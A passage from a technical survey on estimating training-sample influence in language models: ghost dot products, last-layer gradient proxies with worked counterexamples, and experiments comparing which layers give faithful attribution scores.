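The pass gives the dot product between any two samples in the batch, including each training sample's dot product with the validation sample. The same inputs and error signals give the combined gradient for the training step, which excludes the validation sample. The name comes from ghost clipping, a technique from privacy research that finds the lengths of per-sample gradients without building them.

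When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way, the run took almost the same time as ordinary training and was more than 30 times as fast as computing each gradient separately. They also scored a 10-billion-token subset of the Pile, a large text collection. With second-order terms included, about 16 per cent of the texts had negative values. A model trained without those texts needed about 25 per cent fewer steps to reach the same test loss. However, the validation data must be available before training starts, and the method assumes plain gradient descent.

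Adam breaks the identity because it divides each entry of the gradient by a different number, so the result is generally no longer an outer product. Ding and colleagues address this by expanding Adam's denominator to first order around its value at the previous step, which makes the update a linear combination of the sample's gradient and stored averages. On GPT-2, this method processed 87.9 samples per second, compared with 92.4 for ordinary training and 25.6 for separate Adam updates. Its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those from their formula without the shortcut.

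Dot products between training samples' gradients can also be used to estimate how much a model could reveal about each sample. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025) scores each sample by gᵀS⁻¹g, where g is the sample's gradient and S is the sum of the outer products of the other samples' gradients with themselves, plus a constant λ times the identity matrix. With λ = 1 and one other sample, a gradient of length 1 scores 1 if the other gradient is orthogonal to it and 0.5 if the two are identical. S has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, but the calculation needs only the dot products between the gradients in a batch.

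### Sequence length and layer width

Avoiding the gradient doesn't always save computation. For two samples of T tokens each and a layer with N inputs and M outputs, the formula for position pairs takes about T² × (N + M) multiplications. Building a gradient takes about T × N × M multiplications per sample, but each comparison afterwards takes only N × M. Doubling the sequence length quadruples the multiplications for the position-pair formula but only doubles those for building the gradients.

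The table applies these formulas to one of the largest layers in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba. The layer has 3,584 inputs and 18,944 outputs, so its gradient has 68 million entries.

| Tokens per sample | Position pairs, per comparison | Building the gradient, per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6 billion | 35 billion |
| 2,048 | 94 billion | 139 billion |
| 8,192 | 1,512 billion | 556 billion |

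For many samples and a single target, using position pairs and building the gradients take about the same amount of computation at 3,000 tokens. More comparisons favor building the gradients, because each gradient can be reused. Comparing each of 12 samples with each of 12 others takes 144 calculations with position pairs but only 24 gradients, so building the gradients takes slightly less computation even at 512 tokens.

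For each layer, Liu and colleagues estimate whether building the gradients or working without them takes less computation, and use that method. In their test on Pythia-410M with one target, always building the gradients took 16 to 50 per cent longer than choosing for each layer, for sequences of 32 to 512 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, never building them took about 17 per cent longer than choosing.

Sampled responses in reinforcement learning can be much longer than this. In *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025) allowed responses of up to 8,000 or 12,000 tokens, depending on the model. At such lengths the ghost dot product may well be less efficient than building the gradient. It also has little advantage with LoRA, whose added matrices are very narrow. For a LoRA matrix of rank 8, the inputs and error signals take up more memory than the gradient once a sequence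 is longer than about eight tokens.

Memory also limits the method. For one 512-token sample, the inputs and error signals of the 196 linear layers in Qwen2.5-7B's blocks amount to about 1.3 billion numbers. That is a fifth of the 6.5 billion entries in the gradient of those layers, but still far too many to store for millions of samples, so ghost dot products are best suited to comparing samples within the same pass.

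### Following the error signal down the model

The inputs to each layer are available as soon as the model has processed the text. The error signals take more work, because each depends on all the layers above it. For a single predicted token, the loss depends on the layers below the output layer only through the final hidden state at one position. Let f be the derivative of that token's loss with respect to this hidden state. By the chain rule, the error signal in layer k is:

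eₖ = Jₖ₊₁ᵀ Jₖ₊₂ᵀ … J_Lᵀ f

Each J is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one layer's output with respect to the output of the layer below, and L is the last layer before the output layer. Through attention, a hidden state also affects later positions, so the Jacobians have to cover all the positions that feed into the prediction. The full error signal at one position is the sum of the signals from every predicted token that depends on it.

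These Jacobians differ across tokens and sequences because they depend on the attention weights, which units are active and how normalisation rescales the hidden state. The final error signal f therefore doesn't determine the error signals below it.

For example, the layer just below the output layer might have two units that pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. Two tokens both have f = (1, 1), so the dot product of their final error signals is 2. If the first token activates only the first unit and the second token only the second, the error signals below the units are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot product is zero, so a step on one token has no first-order effect on the other through the weights that feed these units.

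The same difference between tokens matters within one sequence. Suppose its two tokens have final error signals (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with the same units active as before. The final error signals add up to zero, but the error signals below the units are (1, 0) and (0, −1), and the gradient there is zero only if both inputs are zero. The chain rule gives each token its own product of Jacobians, so we can add up the final error signals and apply a single matrix to the sum, as Liang and colleagues do for a whole response, only if all the tokens share that matrix.

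Error signals can still keep some of their similarity as they pass back to earlier layers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to its input, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the added part. Apart from the effect of normalisation, the error signal at each layer therefore includes the final layer's error signal unchanged, plus other components that depend on the token. The size of those components relative to the unchanged one has to be measured.

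*Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (Yang, Huang and Liu, 2025) ignores these differences. It calculates the similarity of the inputs in every layer but uses the last layer's error-signal product for all of them, which avoids backpropagation through the rest of the model. In the two-layer example, this gives (4 + 3) × (−1) = −7 instead of the true total of 1, because the method can't represent layers whose error-signal products have opposite signs.

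The shortcut still worked well when Yang and colleagues tested it on GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters. They trained the model and compared scores for batches of 16 samples with Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orderings. Over 100 checkpoints, the average correlation with these values was 0.96 for the shortcut and 0.90 for the ghost score. At one checkpoint the ghost score's correlation fell to almost −0.2, which they attribute to noise that builds up as the error signal passes through the layers.

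That explanation is hard to assess. A ghost score that includes every position pair equals the exact gradient product, so any remaining error should come from the first-order approximation or the optimizer. But Yang and colleagues' formula for the ghost score has only one input and one error signal per sample in each layer. If their code also combined the positions before multiplying, their ghost score was itself an approximation, and the comparison doesn't show that the last layer's error signal is better than the full set.

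## What can the last layer say about the whole update?

A single forward pass, without backpropagation, is enough to compute the gradient of the output layer. Several methods therefore use last-layer quantities in place of the whole gradient. They differ in which quantities they use, and the mathematical arguments for two of them are only partly valid.

### Four proxies from one forward pass

At one token position, let h be the final hidden state, with d entries, p the predicted probabilities and r the token residual. Let W be the output layer, with one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, so that the logits are W h. Four last-layer proxies combine these quantities in different ways, with the sums running over the tokens of a sample:

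| Proxy | Formula | Numbers to store | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-layer gradient | sum of r hᵀ | V × d | All layers below the output layer |
| Sensitivity feature | sum of Wᵀ r | d | The hidden states |
| Squared residual norm | r · r for each token | 1 per token | All directions |
| Hidden-state similarity | sum of h | d | The observed tokens and their probabilities |

These are gradients of the log-probability, so they have the opposite sign from the loss gradients. The minus signs cancel when we multiply two gradients.

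All four proxies need only a forward pass, but the amount of extra work varies. Hidden-state similarity and the squared residual norm use numbers that the model has already computed. The sensitivity feature takes one more multiplication by W at each token, about as much work as computing the logits. The output-layer gradient is by far the largest of the four. In Qwen2.5-7B, where V is 152,064 and d is 3,584, it has 545 million entries, about 7 per cent of the whole model's gradient.

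The proxies can disagree completely about the same pair of samples. Suppose the vocabulary contains only the tokens "big", "large" and "small", with the output-layer rows (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −2). A hidden state of (2, 0) gives every token a logit of 2 and therefore a probability of 1/3. If the next token is "big", the residual is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and the sensitivity feature is (0, 1). The table compares this sample with three others, using cosines for the proxies that have a direction.

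| Other sample | Output-layer gradient | Sensitivity feature | Hidden state | Squared residual norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "large", hidden state (2, 0) | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 for both |
| "small", hidden state (2, 0) | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | 2/3 for both |
| "big", hidden state (−2, 0) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 for both |

The first two columns of cosines are both correct, but they describe different parts of the model. A training step on the output layer raises the probability of "big" and lowers that of "large", because the two tokens compete for probability in the same context. A step on the layers below shifts the hidden state in the direction (0, 1), which makes both words more likely. The last row compares "big" in two different contexts. The change to the output layer is proportional to the hidden state, so a change that raises the probability of "big" in one context lowers it in the other, even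 though shifting the hidden state in the same direction would make "big" more likely in both.

### The output-layer gradient

*SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the output-layer gradient to compare sampled responses in reinforcement learning. It averages r hᵀ over the tokens of each response, computes the dot products between these averages for all pairs of responses in the batch, and adjusts the advantages to reduce cancellation between responses. The proxy only has to preserve the relationships between responses, not the individual entries of the full gradient. On small models, the proxy's cosines had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those of the full gradients.

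The same gradient can also score fixed training examples. Deng, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *For-Value*, rank training examples by the dot product of their output-layer gradients with that of a target:

score = sum over token pairs of (r · r′) × (h · h′)

This is the position-pair formula behind ghost dot products, applied to one layer. Tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty hardly affect the score.

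Deng and colleagues avoid going through every pair of tokens by first adding up the outer products within each sample and then comparing the two resulting matrices. They keep only the rows for tokens that occur in the samples. If two answers contain 250 different tokens between them, this shrinks each matrix in Qwen2.5-7B from 545 million entries to about 900,000. The omitted rows matter only when the model assigns substantial probability in both samples to the same token that occurs in neither. Scoring a set of school mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model took 0.3 hours with this method and 1.4 hours with gradient products over LoRA parameters in all layers.

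Their theoretical justification assumes "unconstrained features", meaning that training can set the hidden state of each context separately. Under this assumption, a step on one sample can't change the hidden states of a different text, so it can affect that text only through the output layer. Their theorem excludes training inputs identical to the target's input because identical contexts would share a hidden state.

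In a real transformer, the same parameters produce all the hidden states, so a step on one sample also changes the hidden states of other texts. The assumption therefore leaves the effect of the lower layers out of the calculation without showing that it is small. In the example with "big" and "large", the lower layers could reverse the sign of the total effect. Deng and colleagues restrict the method to fine-tuning because they think the assumption may fail in pretraining.

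### Hidden-state similarity and representer points

Hidden-state similarity is the simplest way to find training examples that resemble a target. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim et al., 2018) describes a closely related method, representer points, which explains a prediction by splitting it into contributions from individual training examples.

The split follows from a short calculation. Suppose training minimises the average loss over n examples plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared output-layer weights. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to W is zero, so the pull of the data exactly balances the pull of the penalty:

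(1/n) × sum of rᵢ hᵢᵀ = 2λW

Here rᵢ and hᵢ are the residual and hidden state of training example i. Dividing by 2λ and multiplying by the hidden state h′ of a new input gives its logits:

W h′ = 1/(2λn) × sum of rᵢ (hᵢ · h′)

Each training example adds a multiple of its residual to a new input's logits, and the multiple is larger when the two hidden states are more similar. An example labelled "cat" therefore raises the "cat" logit for similar inputs and lowers their other logits. Yeh and colleagues call examples with a positive weight excitatory and those with a negative weight inhibitory.

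The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that the decomposition is exact only with a penalty on the last layer and at a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. Large language models normally stop training before they reach such a point, although one can refit the last layer of a finished model to reach one. The decomposition also takes the hidden states as given, so it doesn't show how training examples shaped the layers that produce them.

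Representer points combine the hidden-state similarity with a residual. Without the residual, the score measures only how similar two contexts' hidden states are when they reach the output layer. In the example above, "big" and "small" after the same context have a hidden-state cosine of 1, although training on one makes the other less likely.

Deng and colleagues removed the residuals from the score by setting r · r′ to 1 for every token pair, leaving only hidden-state similarity. Their test data contained several kinds of sentence transformation, and a good score had to rank training examples of the target's kind above the rest. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of the right kind ranks above one of another kind, so 0.5 is chance. The full score reached 1.000 on both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-2-13B, while hidden-state similarity reached 0.546 on Qwen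 and 0.854 on Llama. The residuals clearly help to recognise the kind of task, but the test didn't measure how much any example changed the loss on the target.

### The sensitivity feature

The sensitivity feature of a token, Wᵀ r, is the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the final hidden state. It is the same vector as the final error signal f in the previous section, apart from the sign. There is a simple way to read it:

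Wᵀ r = row of the observed token − average of all rows, weighted by their probabilities

In the example, the average row is (1, 0). Subtracting it from the row for "big", (1, 1), gives (0, 1). A small shift of the hidden state in this direction raises the log-probability of "big" fastest.

G²RL, the method of Liang and colleagues, averages this vector over the tokens of each sampled response and compares the averages by cosine similarity. It then favours correct responses that push the model in directions other good responses don't cover. The paper's formulas need a small correction, because the paper defines W with one row per vocabulary token but multiplies as if it had one column per token. With one row per token, the logits should be W h and the feature should be Wᵀ r.

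*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same feature and has the same mismatch. Its method, DiRL, gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's hidden state. The weight is high if the hidden state points in a direction that separates prompts requiring reasoning from prompts requiring factual recall. This puts some information about the hidden state back into the feature, but only one number per token. Together, DiRL's additional calculations made each training step take 13 per cent longer than with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 18 per cent longer on a 4-billion-parameter model.

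The sensitivity feature also contains much less information than the residual. The residual has one entry per vocabulary token (152,064 in Qwen2.5-7B), and multiplying by Wᵀ reduces it to d entries (3,584). In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that this step removes 95 to 99 per cent of the gradient's norm, and they consider it a bottleneck that makes training less efficient.

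Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, points out that the part of the residual that doesn't reach the hidden state still trains the output layer. In his experiments, he restricted only the gradient sent to the lower layers and left the output layer's update intact. The results didn't establish that the normal projection is harmful, and none of the alternative routes he tried reliably beat well-tuned backpropagation. Whether or not it is harmful, the projection can make the output-layer gradient and the sensitivity feature disagree, because the gradient contains the whole residual and the feature contains only the part that reaches the layers below.

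### Do all gradients pass through the summed feature?

Liang and colleagues justify their proxy with a stronger argument. For a single token, the chain rule correctly gives the gradient of any layer below the output layer as Bf, where f is now the token's sensitivity feature and B is a matrix that depends on the activations and Jacobians. Their appendix then applies one such matrix to the feature of the whole response:

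claimed gradient = B (f₁ + f₂ + …)

But each token has its own matrix, so the correct formula is:

gradient = B₁f₁ + B₂f₂ + …

Xia and colleagues repeat the claim for their weighted sum.

The following example, which is in neither paper, shows how much the two formulas can differ. The vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and the output layer is the identity matrix. A single lower layer computes the hidden state h = Au from an input u, and the matrix A starts at zero. The response is "a b", with input (1, 0) at the first position and (0, 1) at the second.

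Both hidden states are zero, so both tokens have probability 1/2 at each position. The residuals are (0.5, −0.5) for a and (−0.5, 0.5) for b. Since the output layer is the identity, these are also the sensitivity features, and they add up to (0, 0). Any matrix times the zero vector is zero, so the claimed formula gives the response a zero gradient in A.

The actual gradient is the sum of each feature's outer product with its input:

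(0.5, −0.5)ᵀ (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.5)ᵀ (0, 1) = [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

This matrix has norm 1. A gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of each token in the response from 0.5 to 0.73, so the probability of the whole response rises from 0.25 to 0.53. This can also happen when the hidden states are nonzero. If all the entries of A are 1, both hidden states are (1, 1) and the gradient is the same.

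The cancellation would also distort comparisons between responses. Two identical copies of this response have identical gradients, but the cosine of their summed features is zero, because G²RL adds a small constant to the lengths to avoid dividing by zero. Each copy would look entirely new compared with the other. Exact cancellation should be rare in long responses, but partial cancellation is enough to cause errors, because the direction of the small sum that remains can depend on a few tokens.

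For any nonzero sum, some matrix turns it into the correct gradient, but that matrix would have to be constructed from the gradient itself. It would therefore not fit Liang and colleagues' claim that the matrix depends only on the activations and Jacobians, and we could learn nothing from it about how two responses compare.

Even for single tokens, where the factorisation is correct, samples with similar features can have dissimilar gradients, because the matrices B differ between samples. In the model above, token a has the same feature after the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the two gradients in A are orthogonal.

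The output layer also needs separate treatment because its gradient, r hᵀ, doesn't pass through Wᵀ r. If the model in the "big" and "large" example gives each word a probability of about 1/2, the feature for "big" is close to zero. The layers below then receive almost no gradient, since no shift of the hidden state can distinguish two words with identical rows. The output layer still receives a substantial gradient, and it is the only layer that can learn to distinguish the two words.

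Much of the proxy's usefulness doesn't depend on the faulty step. If a token's feature f is zero, that token contributes nothing to the gradient of any layer below the output layer. If f is short, the contribution is also limited, because the length of Bf is at most the length of f times the largest factor by which B can stretch a vector.

The summed feature f₁ + f₂ + … is also exactly the derivative of the response's log-probability with respect to a small vector added to the final hidden state at every position. The cosine that G²RL computes is therefore the true gradient similarity for a model in which this shared vector is the only trainable parameter. In the counterexample, the derivative is zero because any small shift that raises the log-probability of a at the first position lowers that of b equally at the second.

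How close this cosine is to the whole model's gradient similarity depends on how much the matrices B vary between tokens. In a transformer, these matrices share a part because each layer adds its output to its input. But the gradients also depend on each layer's inputs, which the summed feature omits. The position-pair formula includes those inputs and gives the correct squared norm of 1 in the counterexample.

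### The squared residual norm

Sometimes a method needs only the length of a gradient. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, estimate the squared length of each token's gradient by the squared norm of its residual. With p(y) as the probability of the observed token y, squaring the residual's entries and adding them up gives:

squared residual norm = 1 − 2p(y) + sum of all squared probabilities

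The result depends mainly on the observed token's probability, as these examples with three tokens show. The observed token is listed first in each.

| Probabilities | Calculation | Squared residual norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 1 − 1.8 + 0.815 | 0.015 |
| (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) | 1 − 0.2 + 0.415 | 1.215 |
| (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 1 − 0.2 + 0.82 | 1.62 |

The squared norm is 81 times as large in the second row as in the first, so the residual is nine times as long. The observed token has the same probability in the third row as in the second, but the norm is larger because the model concentrates the remaining probability on one wrong token instead of splitting it between two.

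Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the length of the residual lies between √(N/(N − 1)) × (1 − p(y)) and √2 × (1 − p(y)), where N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. It reaches the lower limit when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other tokens, and the upper limit when all of it falls on one of them. For a large vocabulary, the probability of the observed token therefore determines the squared length to within a factor of two.

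Li and colleagues use the squared norms as weights in an average of rewards, which they subtract from each response's reward to make training more stable. A weighted average doesn't change if all the weights are multiplied by the same constant, so the proxy only has to be proportional to the squared norm of the full gradient, not equal to it.

One estimate of a passage's weight is the sum of its tokens' squared gradient norms. This sum omits the dot products between different tokens' gradients, which are part of the squared norm of the passage's gradient. If 100 tokens had identical gradients, the squared norm of the passage's gradient would be 100 times the sum, and if the tokens' gradients cancelled, it would be zero.

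The appendix of the paper considers estimating these dot products from the residuals as well. For tokens y and y′ with predicted probabilities p and p′, the product of the residuals is:

r · r′ = (1 if y = y′, otherwise 0) − p′(y) − p(y′) + p · p′

This also needs only a forward pass. But the product can be negative, and the factor relating it to the product of the full gradients may differ for every pair of positions. Li and colleagues therefore leave the product out and assume that the gradients within a response tend to point in similar directions.

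### Is the residual's length proportional to the full gradient's?

The argument for proportionality begins with the output layer, whose gradient at one token is r hᵀ, the outer product of the residual r and the hidden state h. The length of this gradient is the length of r times the length of h. Many current models apply RMSNorm just before the output layer, which divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries and so always gives it length √d, or about 60 in Qwen2.5-7B. If h has the same length at every token, the length of the output-layer gradient is proportional to the length of the residual.

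This approximation is good but not exact, because RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. With two coordinates and factors of 2 and 0.5, the normalised vectors (√2, 0) and (0, √2) end up with lengths of 2.83 and 0.71. In a hidden state with thousands of entries, such differences should partly average out.

For the other layers, Li and colleagues assume that the network passes gradients back equally in all directions. If J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to all the parameters, a token's full gradient is Jᵀr, and its squared length is rᵀJJᵀr. The squared length is proportional to r · r, as the proxy requires, if JJᵀ is the same multiple of the identity matrix at every token.

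We can check this assumption by splitting the squared length into two parts:

squared length of full gradient = (r · r) × (h · h) + contribution of the lower layers

The output layer meets the assumption exactly if h has a constant length. The lower layers can't meet it, because their gradients depend on the residual only through Wᵀ r. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual has 152,064 entries and Wᵀ r has 3,584, so the residual can change in at least 148,480 independent directions without affecting the lower layers' gradients.

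In the example with "big" and "large", when all three words are equally likely, the squared residual norm for "big" is 0.67 and the sensitivity feature has length 1. When the model is certain that the next word is "big" or "large", the squared norm only falls to 0.5, but the feature's length falls to nearly zero. The proxy therefore gives the two cases similar weights, even though the lower layers receive almost no gradient in the second.

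If the same fraction of the norm were lost at every token, the large loss that Godey and Artzi measured would cancel in the weighted average. The proxy fails to the extent that this fraction varies between tokens or the lower layers amplify some signals more than others.

Yang and colleagues make the weaker assumption that each layer multiplies an error signal's length by a factor between two positive limits, and conclude that its length at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − p(y). The upper bound is valid, but the lower bound fails at the output layer, where Wᵀ can turn a long residual into a zero vector. Even if the lower bound held, the range would be wide. If each of 28 layers can multiply the length by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, two tokens with the same probability could have error signals that differ in length by a factor of about 390.

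Their measurements support the proxy better than the theory does. While training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles with GRPO, they divided the tokens into four groups by probability. The gradient norm over all the parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − p(y). This suggests that the proxy works when gradients are averaged over wide ranges of probability, but four groups can't show how much the gradients vary among tokens with the same probability.

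A long gradient doesn't always produce a large update either. The squared residual norm describes the gradient of a token's log-probability, but the update also depends on the advantage and on GRPO's clipping rule. In a good response, clipping removes a token's contribution once its probability exceeds a set multiple of its value when the response was sampled. With a limit of 1.2, a token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.013 contributes nothing, although its squared residual norm is still at least 0.97. A token that started at 0.9 can't reach the limit, because its probability can't rise above 1.

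*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports this effect in Qwen2.5-7B. Low-probability tokens had much larger gradients when the model trained on responses it had just sampled. As the model moved further from the version that generated the responses, clipping removed most of the low-probability tokens' contribution, and high-probability tokens dominated. Li and colleagues avoid the problem in their main experiments by training only on fresh responses. For older responses, they propose multiplying each token's squared residual norm by the square of its capped probability ratio.

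## Which layers give the most faithful scores?

Computing scores from the last layer takes the least compute, but these scores can differ from those of the layers below. Researchers have tested the choice of layer in four ways, and the best layer depends on the test. They have compared scores with those from the whole gradient, deleted data and retrained, searched for mislabelled samples, and retrieved or selected training data.

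### Agreement with the whole gradient

SALT, the reinforcement learning method of Chang and colleagues, uses output-layer gradients to measure how the sampled responses in a batch relate to one another. To check this proxy, they compared its results with those from other gradients of the same responses. They used the full gradient on smaller models, where computing it was feasible, and the gradients of individual layers, also called blocks, on larger ones.

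The proxy and the reference each give a cosine similarity for every pair of responses. Rank correlation measures how similarly they order the pairs. Sign agreement is the share of strongly related pairs for which the two cosines have the same sign, so guessing would give 0.5.

The other measures concern the batch as a whole. The participation ratio estimates how many independent directions the gradients cover. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of dot products between all responses, which show how much of the gradients' total squared length falls along each of a set of perpendicular directions:

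participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

If four gradients of length 1 all point the same way, their eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the ratio is 16/16 = 1. If they are all perpendicular to each other, every eigenvalue is 1 and the ratio is 16/4 = 4. SALT rounds the ratio down and treats that many of the strongest directions as dominant. Chang and colleagues checked whether the proxy and the reference gave the same number of dominant directions, and measured how much those directions overlapped, where 1 means complete overlap. They also computed the cosine between the adjusted advantages that SALT would assign from each set of gradients.

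| Reference for the output-layer gradient | Rank correlation | Sign agreement | Error in participation ratio | Overlap of dominant directions | Match in their number | Cosine of adjusted advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, smaller models | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Sampled blocks combined | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Early block | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
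| Middle block | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Late block | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Last block | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Random blocks, average | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Null: shuffled responses | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Null: random vectors | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The proxy's scores have a substantial rank correlation of 0.71 with the full gradient's, but the two are far from interchangeable. The proxy gets the sign wrong for 18 per cent of even the strongly related pairs. The adjusted advantages from the two methods agree better, with a cosine of 0.86. SALT needs only the dominant directions, which the proxy preserved better than the weaker ones in the comparison with the last block.

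Agreement is highest for the last block and falls steadily towards the input. A likely reason is that the error signal changes more the further it passes back from the output layer.

The full gradient includes the output layer, so part of the agreement between their scores is automatic. Agreement with the blocks is not automatic in this way, because they share no parameters with the output layer. The null baselines are also easy to beat. A batch contains several responses to each prompt, and almost any representation of text would rate responses to the same prompt as more similar than responses to different prompts. A comparison with plain hidden-state similarity would show how much the gradient adds.

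The study doesn't cover the summed sensitivity feature that G²RL uses. That feature can differ from the output-layer gradient even in sign, so these figures are not evidence for it.

### Deleting influential samples

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, tested layers by deleting data and retraining. At the time, most influence methods for large models used only the last layer, including the representer points that Yeh had helped to develop. The paper argues that this is a bad choice because the samples' contributions to the last layer largely cancel. It measures this with the cancellation ratio:

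cancellation ratio = (learning rate × lengths of all samples' gradients) / (distance the weights moved)

Both parts of the ratio are sums over the checkpoints. Suppose two samples have gradients of 5 and −4 on a single weight. The lengths add up to 9, but the gradients sum to 1, so the samples together move the weight by only 1 times the learning rate, and the ratio is 9. If the gradients were 5 and 4, the ratio would be 1, which means no cancellation.

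A weight with a high ratio adds large amounts to many samples' scores even though training hardly changes it. Yeh and colleagues expect such weights to make influential samples harder to identify. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output regardless of the input, are an extreme case because nearly every sample has a gradient for them. In a small convolutional network that sorted AG News articles into four topics, the 102 biases had a ratio of 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the other weights.

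In the deletion test, the experimenter removes the training samples with the highest scores for a given target, called proponents, and retrains the model. The experimenter then measures the change in the probability of the target's correct label, averaged over several training runs and several numbers of removed samples, and repeats the process with the lowest-scoring samples, called opponents. If the scores are accurate, removing proponents lowers the probability and removing opponents raises it.

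The table shows the results for the news classifier when the TracIn score includes only one layer's weights, without biases.

| | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation ratio | 1,863 | 2,019 | 3,126 | 2,966 | 2,368 |
| Change after removing proponents | −0.077 | −0.075 | 0.012 | −0.016 | −0.065 |
| Change after removing opponents | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.006 | −0.032 | 0.046 |

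The last layer did badly, as removing its supposed opponents made the correct label less likely. The gradients of different texts were also more alike there, with an average cosine similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.035 in the first layer. The first layer did slightly better than all layers together on proponents and about equally well on opponents. But results from four layers of one small network can't establish that cancellation is the cause, because the later layers differ from the earlier ones in other ways too.

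The first layer of a language model is the embedding layer, and Yeh and colleagues' method, TracIn-WE, computes the TracIn score from its gradients alone. The score is therefore a sum over the words that the training sample and the target share:

TracIn-WE score = sum over shared words of (gradient for the word in the sample · gradient for the word in the target)

This measures more than word overlap, because each gradient has passed back through all the layers above and depends on the context. In one example, Yeh and colleagues compare sentences that all contain "not". The dot product for this word was 0.34 between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but −0.05 between the first sentence and one with "not only", where the word doesn't negate anything. To save computation, one variant keeps only the ten word positions with the largest gradients in each text.

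Yeh and colleagues tested the method on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, fine-tuned to classify text. The tasks were recognising toxic comments, sorting AG News articles, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Each cell in the table gives the change after removing proponents, followed by the change after removing opponents.

| Model and task | TracIn, last layer | TracIn-WE | Word overlap |
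|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, toxicity | −0.013 / 0.023 | −0.100 / 0.149 | −0.067 / 0.063 |
| BERT, AG News | −0.021 / 0.028 | −0.166 / 0.130 | −0.090 / 0.072 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.006 / 0.026 | −0.198 / 0.169 (ten positions) | −0.004 / 0.005 |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | 0.001 / 0.003 | −0.030 / 0.033 | −0.001 / 0.006 |

The paper claims a gain of 4 to 10 times over existing methods. The BERT results broadly fit this, but the RoBERTa results are less clear. On RoBERTa, an influence function restricted to the last layer scored −0.011 and 0.023. TracIn-WE had 2.7 and 1.4 times the effect, but the standard deviations were about as large as the differences between the two methods.

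The last column shows a version of the last-layer score that replaces the similarity of hidden states with a measure of how many distinctive words two texts share. On toxicity and AG News with BERT, this version beat the original last-layer score by a wide margin. Part of TracIn-WE's advantage on these tasks therefore comes from word overlap. On MNLI, where a single negation can reverse the answer, the word-overlap score was useless, but TracIn-WE still worked.

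TracIn-WE can also find influential samples that share no important words with the target, because nearly every text contains the same start and end tokens. Yeh and colleagues tested this by freezing the embeddings during training and restricting the candidates to the 5,000 comments, out of 50,000, with the least word overlap with the target. Removing TracIn-WE's opponents raised the probability of the correct label by 0.026, compared with 0.010 for opponents chosen using the last layer. When they left common tokens out of the TracIn-WE score, the increase was only 0.001. With trainable embeddings, removing samples from this low-overlap group didn't change the predictions, whichever method chose them.

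Yeh and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that produce a single classification, and say it may not hold for models that generate text. Their caution is reasonable, because a two-label classifier has one residual per text, which can point only towards one label or the other. A language model has a residual for every token in the text, with an entry for each token in the vocabulary, so its output-layer gradient can distinguish many more kinds of sample.

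Gradient length may also explain part of the last layer's failure. Yeh and colleagues found that the layer's top proponents were often unrelated to the target, and that different targets shared many of them. They suspect that samples with a large loss dominated the ranking. Dot products have this weakness in any layer, and the experiments didn't include cosine similarity.

### Finding mislabelled samples

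*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) disputes both the cancellation ratio and the preference for embeddings. It proves that a weight with complete cancellation can make it easier to tell a mislabelled sample from a clean one. For example, suppose the two samples have gradients of 2 and −1 on one weight, and 5 and −5 on another. The cancellation ratio is 3 for the first weight and infinite for the second. If a validation example has a gradient of 1 on both weights, the first weight alone gives the samples scores of 2 and −1, a difference of 3. Adding the second weight changes the scores to 7 and −6, a difference of 13.

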